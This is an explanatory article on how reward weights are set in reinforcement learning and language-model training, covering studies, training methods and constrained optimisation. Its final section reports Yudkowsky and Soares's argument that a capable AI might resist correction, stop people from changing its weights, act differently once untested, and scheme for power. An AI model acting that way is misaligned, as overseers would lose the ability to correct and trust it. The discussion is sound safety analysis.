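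All but two participants tried more than one reward function, and the average number tried was about four. Any of the available algorithms could learn from the true objective alone, but 97% of the participants added shaping. Half of them said they made at least one change because of an error they thought they had seen. Others guessed, including one who decided to "just assign some arbitrary small value".

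Sixteen of the 30 participants submitted an invalid reward, meaning one whose best policy was not the best policy for the task. Most of these rewards worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners and failed when they were in opposite corners. One participant gave −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of the two, and 1 for being neither. By a rough calculation, an agent that stays at the water and never eats earns about 0.45 per step. Going back and forth to eat earns about 0.6 per step if the food is three steps away, but less than 0.4 if it is nine steps away, in which case the agent earns more by staying at the water.

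The usual cause was ranking the four conditions from best to worst and giving them numbers in that order, which participants did in 83% of the sessions. With numbers chosen this way, an agent may earn more in total by staying in a mildly good condition than by working towards a very good one, as with the delivery robot that waits at the gate. Only 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards accumulate.

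Overfitting was also common. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on every reward function tried by the 22 participants who had tested several and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts. For 15 of these participants (68%), an earlier function clearly beat the final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant replaced the numbers −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and 1 with −5, 15, 5 and 100. With DDQN, the average number of steps without hunger fell from 28 to 0.2. Divided by 100, the new numbers are close to the old ones, so the size of the rewards probably caused most of the drop.

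The 68% comes from a loose test, because losing with any one of the algorithms was enough to count. When Booth and colleagues averaged over all three algorithms, the share was 46%, in a slightly larger group. The participants were also trying to win with their own algorithm, so a reward that suited only that algorithm may have been a good choice.

Overfitting and invalidity therefore need different remedies. An invalid reward is wrong for any agent that learns well, and more training makes the result worse if it brings the agent closer to the wrong policy. Booth and colleagues detected invalid rewards with value iteration, a standard method for calculating the best policy from a full description of the environment. A designer who has such a description could do the same before training anything. An overfitted reward may describe the task correctly, and the designer can discover the overfitting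 only by trying other learners. If the learner will never change, there may be nothing to fix.

Overfitting spoils comparisons between algorithms. If a team tunes a reward with one algorithm and then tests another on it, the second may do worse only because nobody tuned the reward for it. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two rewards, one to define the problem and one to use as a setting of the learning algorithm. The team can then retune the second reward for each algorithm and still judge all of them by the first.

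The study covers one small task whose true objective was easy to state. Designers who can't state their true objective have no score they could use to detect either fault.

### Search instead of hand design

If people are bad at choosing weights, a computer could search for good ones instead. Mathewson argues that researchers should stop writing reward functions by hand. He cites the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's claim that building human ideas about thinking into AI systems doesn't work in the long run. Designing rewards by hand also takes new effort for every task, and nobody can program a reward into the real world as they can into a game.

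Mathewson's examples show how much work people put into designing rewards. Experts chose a weighted sum of game signals to reward OpenAI's agents in the team game Dota 2. They based it partly on their opinion of what mattered and partly on results, and later adjusted it a handful of times. When the researchers rewarded only winning and losing, training was about ten times slower.

An automatic search could have chosen the Dota weights, because every candidate would have had a true score, the share of games it won. The delivery company has no such score. Its search program could train a thousand robots with different weights, but it couldn't choose among them unless the company first specified how many minutes of delay a broken parcel is worth, which is a value weight. A search can find instrumental weights and weights that correct an agent's errors, because candidates for those can be compared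 using the true objective.

If people judged the candidates directly, watching each of the 5,196 agents in Booth and colleagues' grid for one minute would take one person 87 hours. The company could train a model to imitate the judges, but a search that tries thousands of candidates is likely to find some that the model overrates.

Mathewson largely accepts this. He thinks letting rewards evolve could work but might take a long time. He also asks where the fitness function would come from, and concludes that people would still have to judge whether the resulting behaviour was any good. He argues against formulas written by hand, and expects rewards to keep coming from people through better ways of collecting their preferences.

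Searching takes a lot of computing time even with a clear objective. Booth and colleagues needed between 3 and 11 minutes to train one of the neural-network agents. Training ten agents for each of the 5,196 reward functions would have taken at least 108 days on one machine, just to choose four numbers in a toy world. Booth and colleagues also point out that automated methods usually settle the reward first and then tune the rest of the system. If the best reward depends on the learner, the search should cover both together, which multiplies the number of combinations.

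### Fixed weights in language-model training

Developers now train language models on several rewards at once, and many publish the weight they give each reward. *Magistral* (2025) describes Mistral's first reasoning model. *FEVO* (2025) trains a model to answer financial questions, *MAGE* (2026) trains agents on games and other tasks, and *Enhancing Multi-Modal LLMs Reasoning via Difficulty-Aware Group Normalization* (2026) trains a model to reason about images. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains a model to search for sources and write reports. In *Two is better than one* (2026), a model learns from votes among its own answers and from its own certainty.

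| Source | Rewards and penalties | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| *Magistral* | 0.9 for a correct answer, 0.1 for format, 0.1 for keeping to one language, up to −0.1 for length | The length penalty follows earlier work |
| *FEVO* | 2 for a correct answer, −1.5 for a wrong one, −2 for bad format, −0.5 for mixing languages | The format penalty should lead to well-structured answers |
| *MAGE* | 10 for success, −10 for failure, −0.5 for invalid actions, up to −1 for length | The task should remain the main focus |
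| *Enhancing Multi-Modal LLMs Reasoning via Difficulty-Aware Group Normalization* | 0.9 for a correct answer, 0.1 for format | Format is easier to learn |
| *DEEPRUBRIC* | 0.5 for content, 0.2 for format, 0.2 for citations, 0.1 for searching | The mixture follows earlier work, and content is the main signal |
| *Two is better than one* | 0.5 for votes, 0.5 for certainty | Set empirically |

None of these reasons leads to a particular number. Format is easier to learn, which is a reason to give it less weight than correctness, but that reason supports a weight of 0.2 just as well as 0.1.

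Rough weights may be enough when one reward is much larger than the rest. Under Mistral's rules, a correct answer in the right format scores at least 0.9 and a wrong answer at most 0.2, so the small rewards can never make a wrong answer outrank a correct one. The developers could have doubled all the small rewards without changing that.

Some developers avoid setting an exchange rate between rewards by making one reward a condition for another. Mistral gives an answer in the wrong format 0 without checking whether it is correct. If it instead added 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for format, a correct answer in the wrong format would get 0.9. *R3S* (2026) gives 1 to a correct answer that passes checks on format, language and repetition, 0.1 to a wrong answer that passes them, and 0 to anything else. In Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), an answer whose reasoning isn't marked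 off properly gets −1 instead of its accuracy score.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) assigns each general query to either a helpfulness set or a safety set and scores the answer with only the matching reward. Nobody has to decide how much helpfulness a unit of safety is worth. But the mixture of queries acts much like a weight, since a model that sees more safety queries learns more from the safety reward. An answer to a query from the helpfulness set also gets no reward for being safe.

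### What happens when the weights change

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of changing a weight. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on maths problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length.

Cutting the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had almost no effect. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the share of overlong answers changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. It clearly rose only when the weight was cut to 0.25. Liu and colleagues explain that a short answer is much easier to produce than a correct one, so training optimizes the easy reward first at almost any weight.

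They then changed the rule so that a short answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct. The share of long answers then rose steadily as the length weight fell, as a designer would expect. With both weights at 1 and their own training method, the change raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7% and the share of long answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. Changing the form of the reward had a larger effect than halving its weight. Mapping the effects of this one weight took 16 training runs, with two forms of the reward and two training methods.

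The training method can change what a weight does. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model writes several answers to the same question. The program adds up each answer's rewards, subtracts the group's average total and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the totals vary. The result determines how strongly the model learns from each answer.

Suppose a group has two answers. If one scores 1 and the other scores 0.1 because it is wrong, the calculation gives +1 and −1. If both are correct but score 1.1 and 1 because only one keeps to a single language, the calculation again gives +1 and −1. The gap between the scores in the second group is a ninth of the gap in the first, but the language reward has as strong an effect there as correctness has in the first group. *GDPO*, Liu and colleagues' alternative, applies the calculation to each reward separately and then multiplies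 the results by the weights.

The choice of calculation had a large effect when a small model was trained to use software tools, even though the rewards stayed the same. The reward ranged from −3 to 3 for correctness and was 0 or 1 for format.

| Training method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| *GDPO* | 32.8% | 80.7% |

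Anyone who tuned the format weight with the first method and then switched to the second would have had to tune it again. *Magistral*, however, reports no significant difference in test results or answer length between three ways of scaling the rewards. Correctness dominates Mistral's rewards, so the scaling had less effect on the balance between them.

*Two is better than one* describes the same problem with units that the delivery robot had. The reward for votes runs from 0 to 1, but the reward for certainty depends on the size of the model's vocabulary. When the developers added the two before scaling, certainty influenced the model about ten times as strongly as votes did, and accuracy fell. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* that after separate scaling, each reward still affects every token of an answer equally, even if it concerns only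 a few. Their method directs each reward to the tokens it concerns, and models trained with it learned faster and performed better on three kinds of task.

Longer training can also overturn a choice of weights. Liu and colleagues trained a smaller maths model with GRPO for 500 steps, and its correctness score began to fall after about 400. A developer who had compared weights in 300-step runs would have missed the decline.

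The same weight can even have opposite results on different training data. To keep a model exploring, Mistral's researchers tried a bonus for entropy, which measures how varied the model's choices of the next token are. Entropy fell despite the bonus when they trained on maths alone, but rose sharply at the same weight when they added programming problems. They dropped the bonus and maintained exploration with another setting of the algorithm, which they also adjusted during training.

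Adding a reward can make existing weights work less well. Liu and colleagues trained a model to write programs with rewards for passing tests and for short answers, then added a third for code that runs without errors. On one set of problems, the share of programs with errors fell from 36.2% to 28.0%, but the share of tests passed also fell, from 48.4% to 45.1%. To recover the old pass rate, a developer would have to tune all three weights together.

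## Inferring, adjusting and extrapolating weights

Tuning is slow because each training run tests only one set of weights. Designers need fewer runs if the agent treats the weights they chose as a clue to what they want, if the weights can change during a run, or if good weights can be predicted from cheaper runs.

### Stated weights as evidence

Designers choose weights with particular situations in mind. Suppose the delivery company sets its robot's weights while looking at a map of paths and lawns. Those weights may suit lawns, but they are a poor guide to wet cement, which wasn't on the map. Inverse reward design, a method from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, lets an agent work out which of its weights it can rely on.

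The agent needs the designer's weights, a model of the environment the designer had in mind, and a way to predict how it would behave there under any other weights. It also needs a prior P(w), the probability it gives each possible set of true weights w before it takes the designer's weights into account. The method assumes that designers tend to pick weights that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. The probability that w is the true set is then proportional to

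P(w) × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

φ lists how much of each quantity the agent collects in that environment when it follows the designer's weights, so w·φ is that behaviour's true score if w is the true set of weights. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every set of weights the designer could have written, each with its own φ. The fraction is therefore high when the designer's weights do well compared with the alternatives. A larger β means the agent trusts the designer more.

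For example, suppose every square costs the robot 1 point, and on the company's map it can reach a customer across 4 squares of lawn or along 6 squares of path. The engineer can set an extra penalty of 0 or 1 for each square of lawn, and writes 1, which sends the robot along the path. If the true penalty is 1, the path is worth −6 and the lawn −8. If the true penalty is 0, the lawn is worth −4. With β at 1, the probability that the engineer would write 1 is

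e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁸) = 0.88 if the true penalty is 1

e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁴) = 0.12 if the true penalty is 0

If the robot considered both penalties equally likely at first, it now gives the penalty of 1 a probability of 88%.

The weight on wet cement stays as uncertain as before, even if the engineer wrote down a cement weight of 0. Neither route on the map crosses cement, so its true weight doesn't affect the top or bottom of the fraction.

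Suppose the robot is on a street where the short route has 3 squares, one of them wet cement, and the detour has 6 squares of path. It considers cement weights of −20, 0 and 20 equally likely. These average 0, so a robot that maximises its expected score takes the short route, which has an expected score of −3, compared with −6 for the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the agent sample weights from its probability distribution and pick the route with the highest worst-case score. The short route could score −23, so the robot takes the detour.

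They tested this in a grid world with lava in place of cement. The designer's map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the test map was lava. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square, and the designer had fitted the reward to examples of dirt, grass and the target. In both versions, the cautious robot ran into lava less often than a robot that took the designer's weights literally. The task became much harder for both robots when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

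Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a cautious robot would also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold, and they expect that agents will need to ask the designer about such cases. The designer must also choose how cautious to make the robot. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several options, such as planning for the worst reward in each state or over a whole route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose theirs by comparing how well the options performed, so some trial and error remained.

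The inference also depends on what the designer supplies. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the method assumes the agent's behaviour and the set of possible proxies are known. The prior has to include something close to the true weights, and the designer's weights have to work reasonably well on the original map.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* combines evidence from several maps. A designer writes a separate reward for each map, and the robot multiplies the probabilities as if the rewards were independent observations of the same true weights. A map with cement on it would then provide the evidence about cement that the first map lacked. But if the designer underrates broken parcels on every map, the calculation counts one repeated error as several pieces of evidence.

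### Limits in place of weights

When the company wanted a smoothness of at least 0.8, it could calculate the right weight, the limit's shadow price, because it had a formula for the trade-off curve. Constrained reinforcement learning finds that weight without the formula. The designer chooses a limit on some cost, and the program adjusts the weight λ on that cost by the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + η(cost − limit))

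The step size η sets how fast λ moves. When the cost is above the limit, λ rises, and when the cost is below it, λ falls, though never below zero.

In this example, the robot has its original motor and maximises speed minus λ times roughness, where roughness is 1 minus smoothness and must not exceed 0.2. The weight λ starts at 0, η is 2, and we assume the robot learns the best driving style for each λ before the next update.

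| Update | λ before | Speed | Roughness | Roughness minus limit | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 0.53 | 0.15 | −0.05 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.55 | 0.17 | −0.03 | 1.44 |

The first update overshoots, and the next two lower λ because the robot is driving more smoothly than it has to. By the tenth update, λ is 1.336, close to the 4/3 the company calculated. With the faster motor, λ would settle at 8/3 under the same rule, without anyone having to notice that the old weight was wrong.

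If the program waited for the robot to finish learning before each update, it would need as many training runs as tuning. In practice, it updates λ during a single run. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) updates the policy quickly and λ slowly, so the policy stays close to the best one for the current weight. λ can still oscillate. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) points out that the rule responds to the accumulated excess, as some industrial controllers do, so λ can stay high for a while after the cost has fallen. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) found such oscillations and reduced them with a modified rule, which also reached the limit sooner.

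Searching for fixed weights gets harder as the number of requirements grows. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that had to reach a goal while meeting up to three other requirements, including staying out of lava. The researchers tried seven values for each penalty, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. With three requirements, this took 343 training runs, and none produced a policy that met the requirements and did the task well.

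With a single limit, a fixed weight can do well if someone has tested enough values. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared an adjusted weight with the best fixed one from its training tasks. The adjusted weight earned more reward in three simulated environments and less in two, mostly by small margins. But the best fixed weight was 0.3 for one simulated walking robot and 10 for another, so a weight copied from one to the other would have been far off.

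The rule comes with a guarantee about the average cost. Each update raises λ by at least η(cost − limit), because the maximum with zero can only push λ up. Adding up K updates gives

average excess over the limit ≤ (final λ − initial λ) / (ηK)

For the three updates in the table, this is 1.44/6 = 0.24, which matches the average of the excesses. If λ is near 4/3 after 100 updates, the average excess is at most about 0.007. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) proves a version of this result and describes its limits. The result doesn't bound the number of bad episodes, so the robot may break many parcels while λ is still rising. It also doesn't help if the agent learns from a cost predictor that can't detect some unsafe action. The measured cost then keeps raising λ, but the agent has no incentive to avoid that action.

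The average over training can also meet a limit while the policy itself is unstable. For the earlier agent, which must choose a penalised action at least half the time, the rule pushes λ back and forth across the shadow price of 1. The average meets the limit, but the final policy either always takes the action or never does. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) makes a similar objection about language models, where a developer can't average the policies from different stages of training.

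It proposes a fixed penalty that applies only above the limit. For the robot, the score would be

speed − k × max(0, roughness − 0.2)

Any k above 4/3 then leads to a smoothness of exactly 0.8, because the robot loses more than it gains by driving more roughly and gains nothing by driving more smoothly. An ordinary weight of 2 on roughness would slow the robot from 0.60 to 0.45. With the new penalty, the designer only needs a k that is certainly large enough, which is much easier to choose in advance than an exact weight.

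For language models, a limit can come directly from the budget for running them. *LACONIC* (2026) sets an average number of tokens per answer from targets for delay and computing cost, and adjusts the weight on length during training. Limiting the average lets the model write more on hard problems. Safe RLHF, as *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes it, learns separate measures of helpfulness and harm from people's judgements, then maximises helpfulness while limiting average harm. An average is less suitable for harm than for length, because an average harm of 0.1 could mean mild harm in every answer or severe harm in one answer out of ten. Later methods therefore require a high probability of safety or restrict the whole distribution of harm.

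Choosing the limit itself sometimes takes trial and error. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a method that stops an agent from pursuing a learned reward too far. To find that point, the researchers first trained agents to maximise the reward without restraint and scored them with a second model that stood in for the true objective. Objectives without a limit still need weights. The method in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) automatically adjusts the weights on hard limits, but somebody has to choose the weights on everything else.

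### Weights that change with what the model has learned

Some developers have no limit to enforce but want to avoid spending training time on rewards the model has already mastered. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses gradients to adjust the weights. A reward's gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters would raise that reward fastest, and how fast it would rise. An objective gains weight if its gradient is steep and points the same way as the others.

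At each step, the program calculates an influence for each objective, multiplies the objective's weight by the exponential of its scaled influence, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. If three objectives start at 1/3 each and their scaled influences are 0.2, 0 and −0.1, the new weights are 0.39, 0.32 and 0.29.

Lu and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems accurately, briefly and clearly. They compared their method with three fixed settings, which gave accuracy a weight of 0.25, 0.33 or 0.5. The results are averages over the best trade-offs from each training run.

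| Training algorithm | Accuracy, fixed weights | Accuracy, adjusted weights | Tokens, fixed weights | Tokens, adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 83.0–83.6% | 83.6% | 831–861 | 650 |
| REINFORCE | 75.5–76.4% | 80.2% | 1,336–1,375 | 1,202 |
| RLOO | 81.5–83.0% | 82.0% | 824–1,100 | 701 |

The adjusted weights always gave shorter answers and also improved clarity, but one fixed setting was more accurate with RLOO. Doubling the fixed weight on accuracy made almost no difference with GRPO, which fits Liu and colleagues' finding that modest changes in a weight often have no effect. The baselines therefore cover a narrow range of behaviour, and a wider search might have found a better fixed setting. For two other models, shortening the answers reduced accuracy, and adjusting the weights helped little.

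Lu and colleagues also tested a method that keeps the designer's weights and multiplies the whole reward by a number between 0.5 and 2, depending on whether the latest version of the model extends the trade-off curve. Its results were mixed. GRPO normally divides by the group's standard deviation, which would cancel the multiplier because it is the same for every answer in a step. Some of the differences may therefore be chance.

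Calculating a separate gradient for each objective is slow. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, use a cheaper signal, the standard deviation of a reward divided by its mean. For a reward of 1 or 0 that a fraction p of answers earn, this is

√((1 − p)/p)

A reward's weight is 1 when half the answers earn it and about 0.1 when 99% do. If 50% of answers earn the format reward and 99% earn the correctness reward, format gets 91% of the total weight.

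Their training runs show why a designer might struggle to set such weights in advance. When a model learned to use software tools, its correctness levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, while its format score was still near zero. Format was harder to learn than correctness in this task, whereas the developers of an image-reasoning model had given format a small weight because it was easier to learn.

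| Task and model size | Training method | Equal weights | Gradient-based weights | *SAW* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, 1.5 billion | GRPO | 32.6% | 33.4% | 33.5% |
| Tool use, 1.5 billion | *GDPO* | 33.8% | 33.9% | 34.0% |
| Tool use, 3 billion | GRPO | 36.3% | 35.6% | 36.4% |
| Tool use, 3 billion | *GDPO* | 35.6% | 36.4% | 36.6% |
| Summaries (score out of 20), 1.5 billion | GRPO | 18.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
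| Summaries (score out of 20), 1.5 billion | *GDPO* | 18.8 | 18.9 | 19.1 |

*SAW* added less than 3% to the time per training step, while the gradient-based weights added 159% to 189%. The gains on tool use were at most about one percentage point. Each score averages four evaluations of a trained model, so the scores don't show how much the results would vary if He and colleagues repeated the training. They tested only two rewards at a time.

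The signal also depends on where a reward's scale starts. A reward with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a signal of 0.25. The tool-use reward for correctness starts at −3, so the program adds 3 to make it positive. This raises a mean of 2 to 5, and the same standard deviation then gives a signal of 0.1.

Other methods correct for the way GRPO combines rewards. *MO-GRPO* (2025) shows that GRPO favours whichever reward varies most, and rescales the rewards to remove this advantage. *CorrGRPO* (2026) separates the effect of scale from the effect of correlation between rewards. If two rewards each have a standard deviation of 1, their sum has a standard deviation of 2 when they are perfectly correlated but only 1 when their correlation is −0.5. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the sum, so it learns less strongly from positively correlated rewards.

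A developer can do some of this rescaling before training. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) measures how much each reward varies on about 5% of the training data and divides the reward by that amount. But it also doubles the weight on covering the right topics, a factor chosen by testing.

None of these calculations includes how much anyone values an objective. If 99.9% of answers earned a safety reward and 50% earned a format reward, *SAW* would give safety about 3% of the weight. That weight would grow again only after the model had started to give more unsafe answers. He and colleagues let developers multiply the weights by their own priorities, but someone still has to choose those numbers.

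Better ways of combining rewards don't settle such priorities either. When Liu and colleagues scaled each reward separately, their three maths models were between 2.3 and 6.3 percentage points more accurate on AIME problems than with GRPO. Yet all three were less accurate than before training, one by 6.8 points, because the training also made their answers much shorter. Whether the shorter answers were worth the lost accuracy depends on how much long answers cost.

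### Rewards written by language models

A language model can draft a reward function from a task description and a simulator's code, before any training. *Eureka* (2023) is the best-known system of this kind. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that in each round of *Eureka*, the language model writes several reward functions, the system trains a policy on each, and the language model revises the one that worked best.

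To guide the revision, *Eureka* gives the language model the success rate and the size of each part of the reward throughout training. It tells the model to rewrite the whole function if success stays near zero; to rescale, rewrite or drop any part that hardly changes; and to rescale any part that is much larger than the others. A designer could often check before training whether one part is much larger than the others, but only a training run can show that an agent isn't improving on some part of the reward.

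*Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that *Eureka* matched human experts at designing rewards and solved tasks that hand-written rewards had not. Those rewards were revised after training, so the result doesn't show how good the first drafts were. The button-pressing task described earlier suggests that a language model's first drafts can include a good reward, but identifying it among the eight drafts took eight training runs.

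*Language Models as Efficient Reward Function Searchers for Custom-Environment Multi-Objective Reinforcement* (2024) has the language model estimate how large each part of the reward will be and choose weights that put the parts on the same scale. These weights are derived, but they are only the starting point for a search. For the delivery robot, typical values of 75 metres per minute and 9 intact parcels would make a parcel worth about 8 metres per minute, while the company valued it at 20.

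In *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment* (2024), the language model proposes the form of the reward, and the system fits its parameters by ranking examples of the robot's behaviour. Text2Reward, another system in the 2024 survey, runs the trained policy and collects human feedback. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such methods often still need human feedback or extensive search, and tries to simplify the task by splitting it into short stages, each with its own reward.

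### Predictions from smaller runs

Developers of large models often choose settings by finding the best value in several small runs, fitting a curve, and extrapolating to a large run. The curve is usually a power law, in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor multiplies the other by another fixed factor. For example, if the best batch size (the number of examples per update) doubles with each tenfold increase in computing power, from 64 to 128 to 256, it should be 512 after the next tenfold increase.

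Extrapolation works for some settings in reinforcement learning. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size, batch size and learning rate follow power laws as computing power grows. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) fitted a power law to the performance of maths models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and used it to predict the performance of a model with 72 billion. It also used the early steps of a run to predict the rest. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) extrapolated an agent's performance in a video game to longer training.

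None of these laws predicts a reward weight, and nobody appears to have shown that the best weights for small agents predict the best weights for large ones. Such extrapolation could work in simple cases. On the delivery robot's trade-off curve, the shadow price of the smoothness limit is 4/3 times the top speed. An engineer who found shadow prices of 4/3 and 8/3 for top speeds of 1 and 2 could correctly predict 16/3 for a top speed of 4.

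That prediction depends on the curve keeping its shape. A line fitted to Pan and colleagues' smaller networks would have missed the sudden changes in behaviour they saw in some larger ones. The best weight can also be hard to locate in the small runs if a wide range of weights looks equally good, as with Liu and colleagues' length reward.

A proper test of extrapolating weights across model sizes would need a true objective that researchers can measure at every size. If they tried five weights at each of four sizes, with three runs of each, they would need 60 runs before predicting the weight for a fifth, larger size, and several more at that size to check the prediction. Constrained training could reduce the 60 runs to 12, because each run finds the weight that meets a given limit, so researchers would not have to try five. The 12 runs would show whether the weights follow a smooth curve,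 but the larger model might still learn a behaviour that none of the smaller ones could manage.

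## When a failed trial cannot be repeated

When a large model learns a behaviour that smaller models could not, its developers normally find out by training it, then correct the reward weights and train it again. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that developers could not do this with an AI system capable enough to resist correction. Their argument concerns AI design as a whole, and reward weights are one of the things a designer would have to get right.

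### The single-attempt argument

In 1982, engineers on Earth sent new software to the Viking 1 lander on Mars to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the lander's antenna. The engineers had made the software replaceable so that they could fix mistakes, but this mistake left the lander unable to receive a correction, and they never regained contact. Yudkowsky tells this story in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), an essay about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

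Applied to reward weights, his argument has four steps.

1. A sufficiently capable system with the wrong weights could do things that nobody can reverse, such as preventing people from changing the weights.
2. Any test that people can afford to fail uses a system that can't yet do this.
3. A system may behave differently once it can, so good test results don't prove that its weights are right.
4. Designers therefore need to understand the system well enough to know whether the results will carry over.

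Many wrong weights do no lasting damage. If a language model is trained with too much weight on brevity, its answers will be too short, and its developer can retrain it. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggests that the key question is how often a failure would produce a system that schemes to gain power, rather than one that merely exploits its reward. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls their central thesis unproven. It lists as open questions how hard it is to make AI systems do what people intend, whether a system that didn't would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system is built.

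The claim that tests differ from the real situation is easier to support. NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel vapour had leaked past a valve during eleven months in zero gravity and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers could put a probe in a vacuum chamber, but they couldn't reproduce that journey on the ground. According to Adler's review, the book similarly compares controlling superintelligence to landing a craft on Mars, where engineers can only approximate the conditions until the craft enters the atmosphere.

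Running more tests doesn't remove the difference between test routes and real ones. If a robot drives 300 test routes without a serious failure, its designer can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of such routes, because a robot that failed on 1% would complete all 300 only 4.9% of the time. This calculation assumes that the real routes resemble the test routes, so it can't be used to estimate the failure rate on a kind of route the robot has never driven.

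Unlike a space probe, a capable AI system might also recognise the difference between a test and real use. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to decide whether to trust them with a billion, even though a thief who can think ahead will return the ten.

Yudkowsky denies that designers should work everything out from theory, though critics often take him to mean this. NASA learned from earlier probes and tests, and he thinks its understanding of physics is why the Mars Observer came close to succeeding. He also rejects the reply that developers get many attempts because they can build many smaller systems. A company that can redesign a shoe as often as it likes can still run out of money only once. He concludes that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding.

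The argument therefore requires a reason to expect that a weight will still work in a situation nobody has observed, whether it came from a calculation or a trial. This isn't a reason to prefer calculating weights to testing them. A weight calculated from a description of the environment is just as untried in that situation, and the description may leave out whatever goes wrong there.

Calculation can sometimes reveal a danger that ordinary operation hasn't. According to another reader of the essay, at least two people had worked out before 1986 how a Chernobyl-type reactor could explode, in the circumstances in which one later did. The authorities thought a technical fix too expensive and told operators to avoid those circumstances. But the control system didn't display the quantity operators needed to watch, which a computer in a separate building had to calculate. If this account is right,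 the authorities responded poorly to a good calculation.

### Drives that worked for a while

Yudkowsky and Soares use human evolution to explain why good behaviour in training may not last. According to *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, part of the online supplement to their book, people's separate drives served reproduction well for a long time, until people became capable enough to invent birth control.

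The book's chapter on this subject is called "You Don't Get What You Train For". Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that a taste for sweet and fatty food once led people to eat healthily, but that the small mismatch between what people pursued and what was good for them grew large when they invented fast food. The authors also doubt that engineers could foresee such a mismatch. According to AI Frontiers' summary of the book, an engineer looking at a model's billions of internal parameters knows even less than someone trying to predict a person's behaviour from a printout of their DNA.

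Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI systems that would learn the way brains do, tells the story with a designer in place of evolution, which he doesn't find a useful comparison here. About 100,000 years ago, a demigod called Ev sets out to design humans who will pass on their genes. She gives them a powerful ability to learn during their lives, and then she needs a reward function. She wants them to avoid injury, so she installs pain. She wants them to eat sugary food, so she puts a detector for sweetness on the tongue and makes its reward depend on hunger. She tests the new humans on the African savannah, fixing faults and adjusting the settings until she is satisfied. Then she leaves them alone for 100,000 years.

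Ev does nearly everything a careful designer could do. She has a sensible reason for each drive and tunes the drives in the environment where people will live. Yet she would probably be surprised to see people eat ice cream, explore imaginary worlds in video games, avoid ladders out of superstition and take drugs to reduce the appetite she gave them.

Most of these surprises don't come from badly chosen weights. Suppose people pick the food with the highest value of

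(sweetness weight × sweetness) + bulk

and the foods have these properties.

| Food | Sweetness | Bulk | True benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ripe fruit | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Tuber | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Ice cream | 9 | 1 | 2 |

On the savannah, which has only fruit and tubers, a sweetness weight of 1 is perfect, because each food's score equals its benefit. Any weight above 0.5 leads people to choose the fruit. Once ice cream is invented, it scores 10 at a weight of 1, twice the fruit's score. Ice cream beats fruit at any weight above 1/6, so no weight makes people choose the fruit both before and after its invention. More careful tuning on the savannah would not have helped Ev, because the formula needed another term, and she would have had to imagine ice cream to know that.

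People who take the appetite drugs lower the weight that Ev put on food, so even a perfectly chosen weight would last only until people changed it. The superstition about ladders has little to do with weights or new foods, since Ev installed no drive concerning ladders and people learn the habit from each other.

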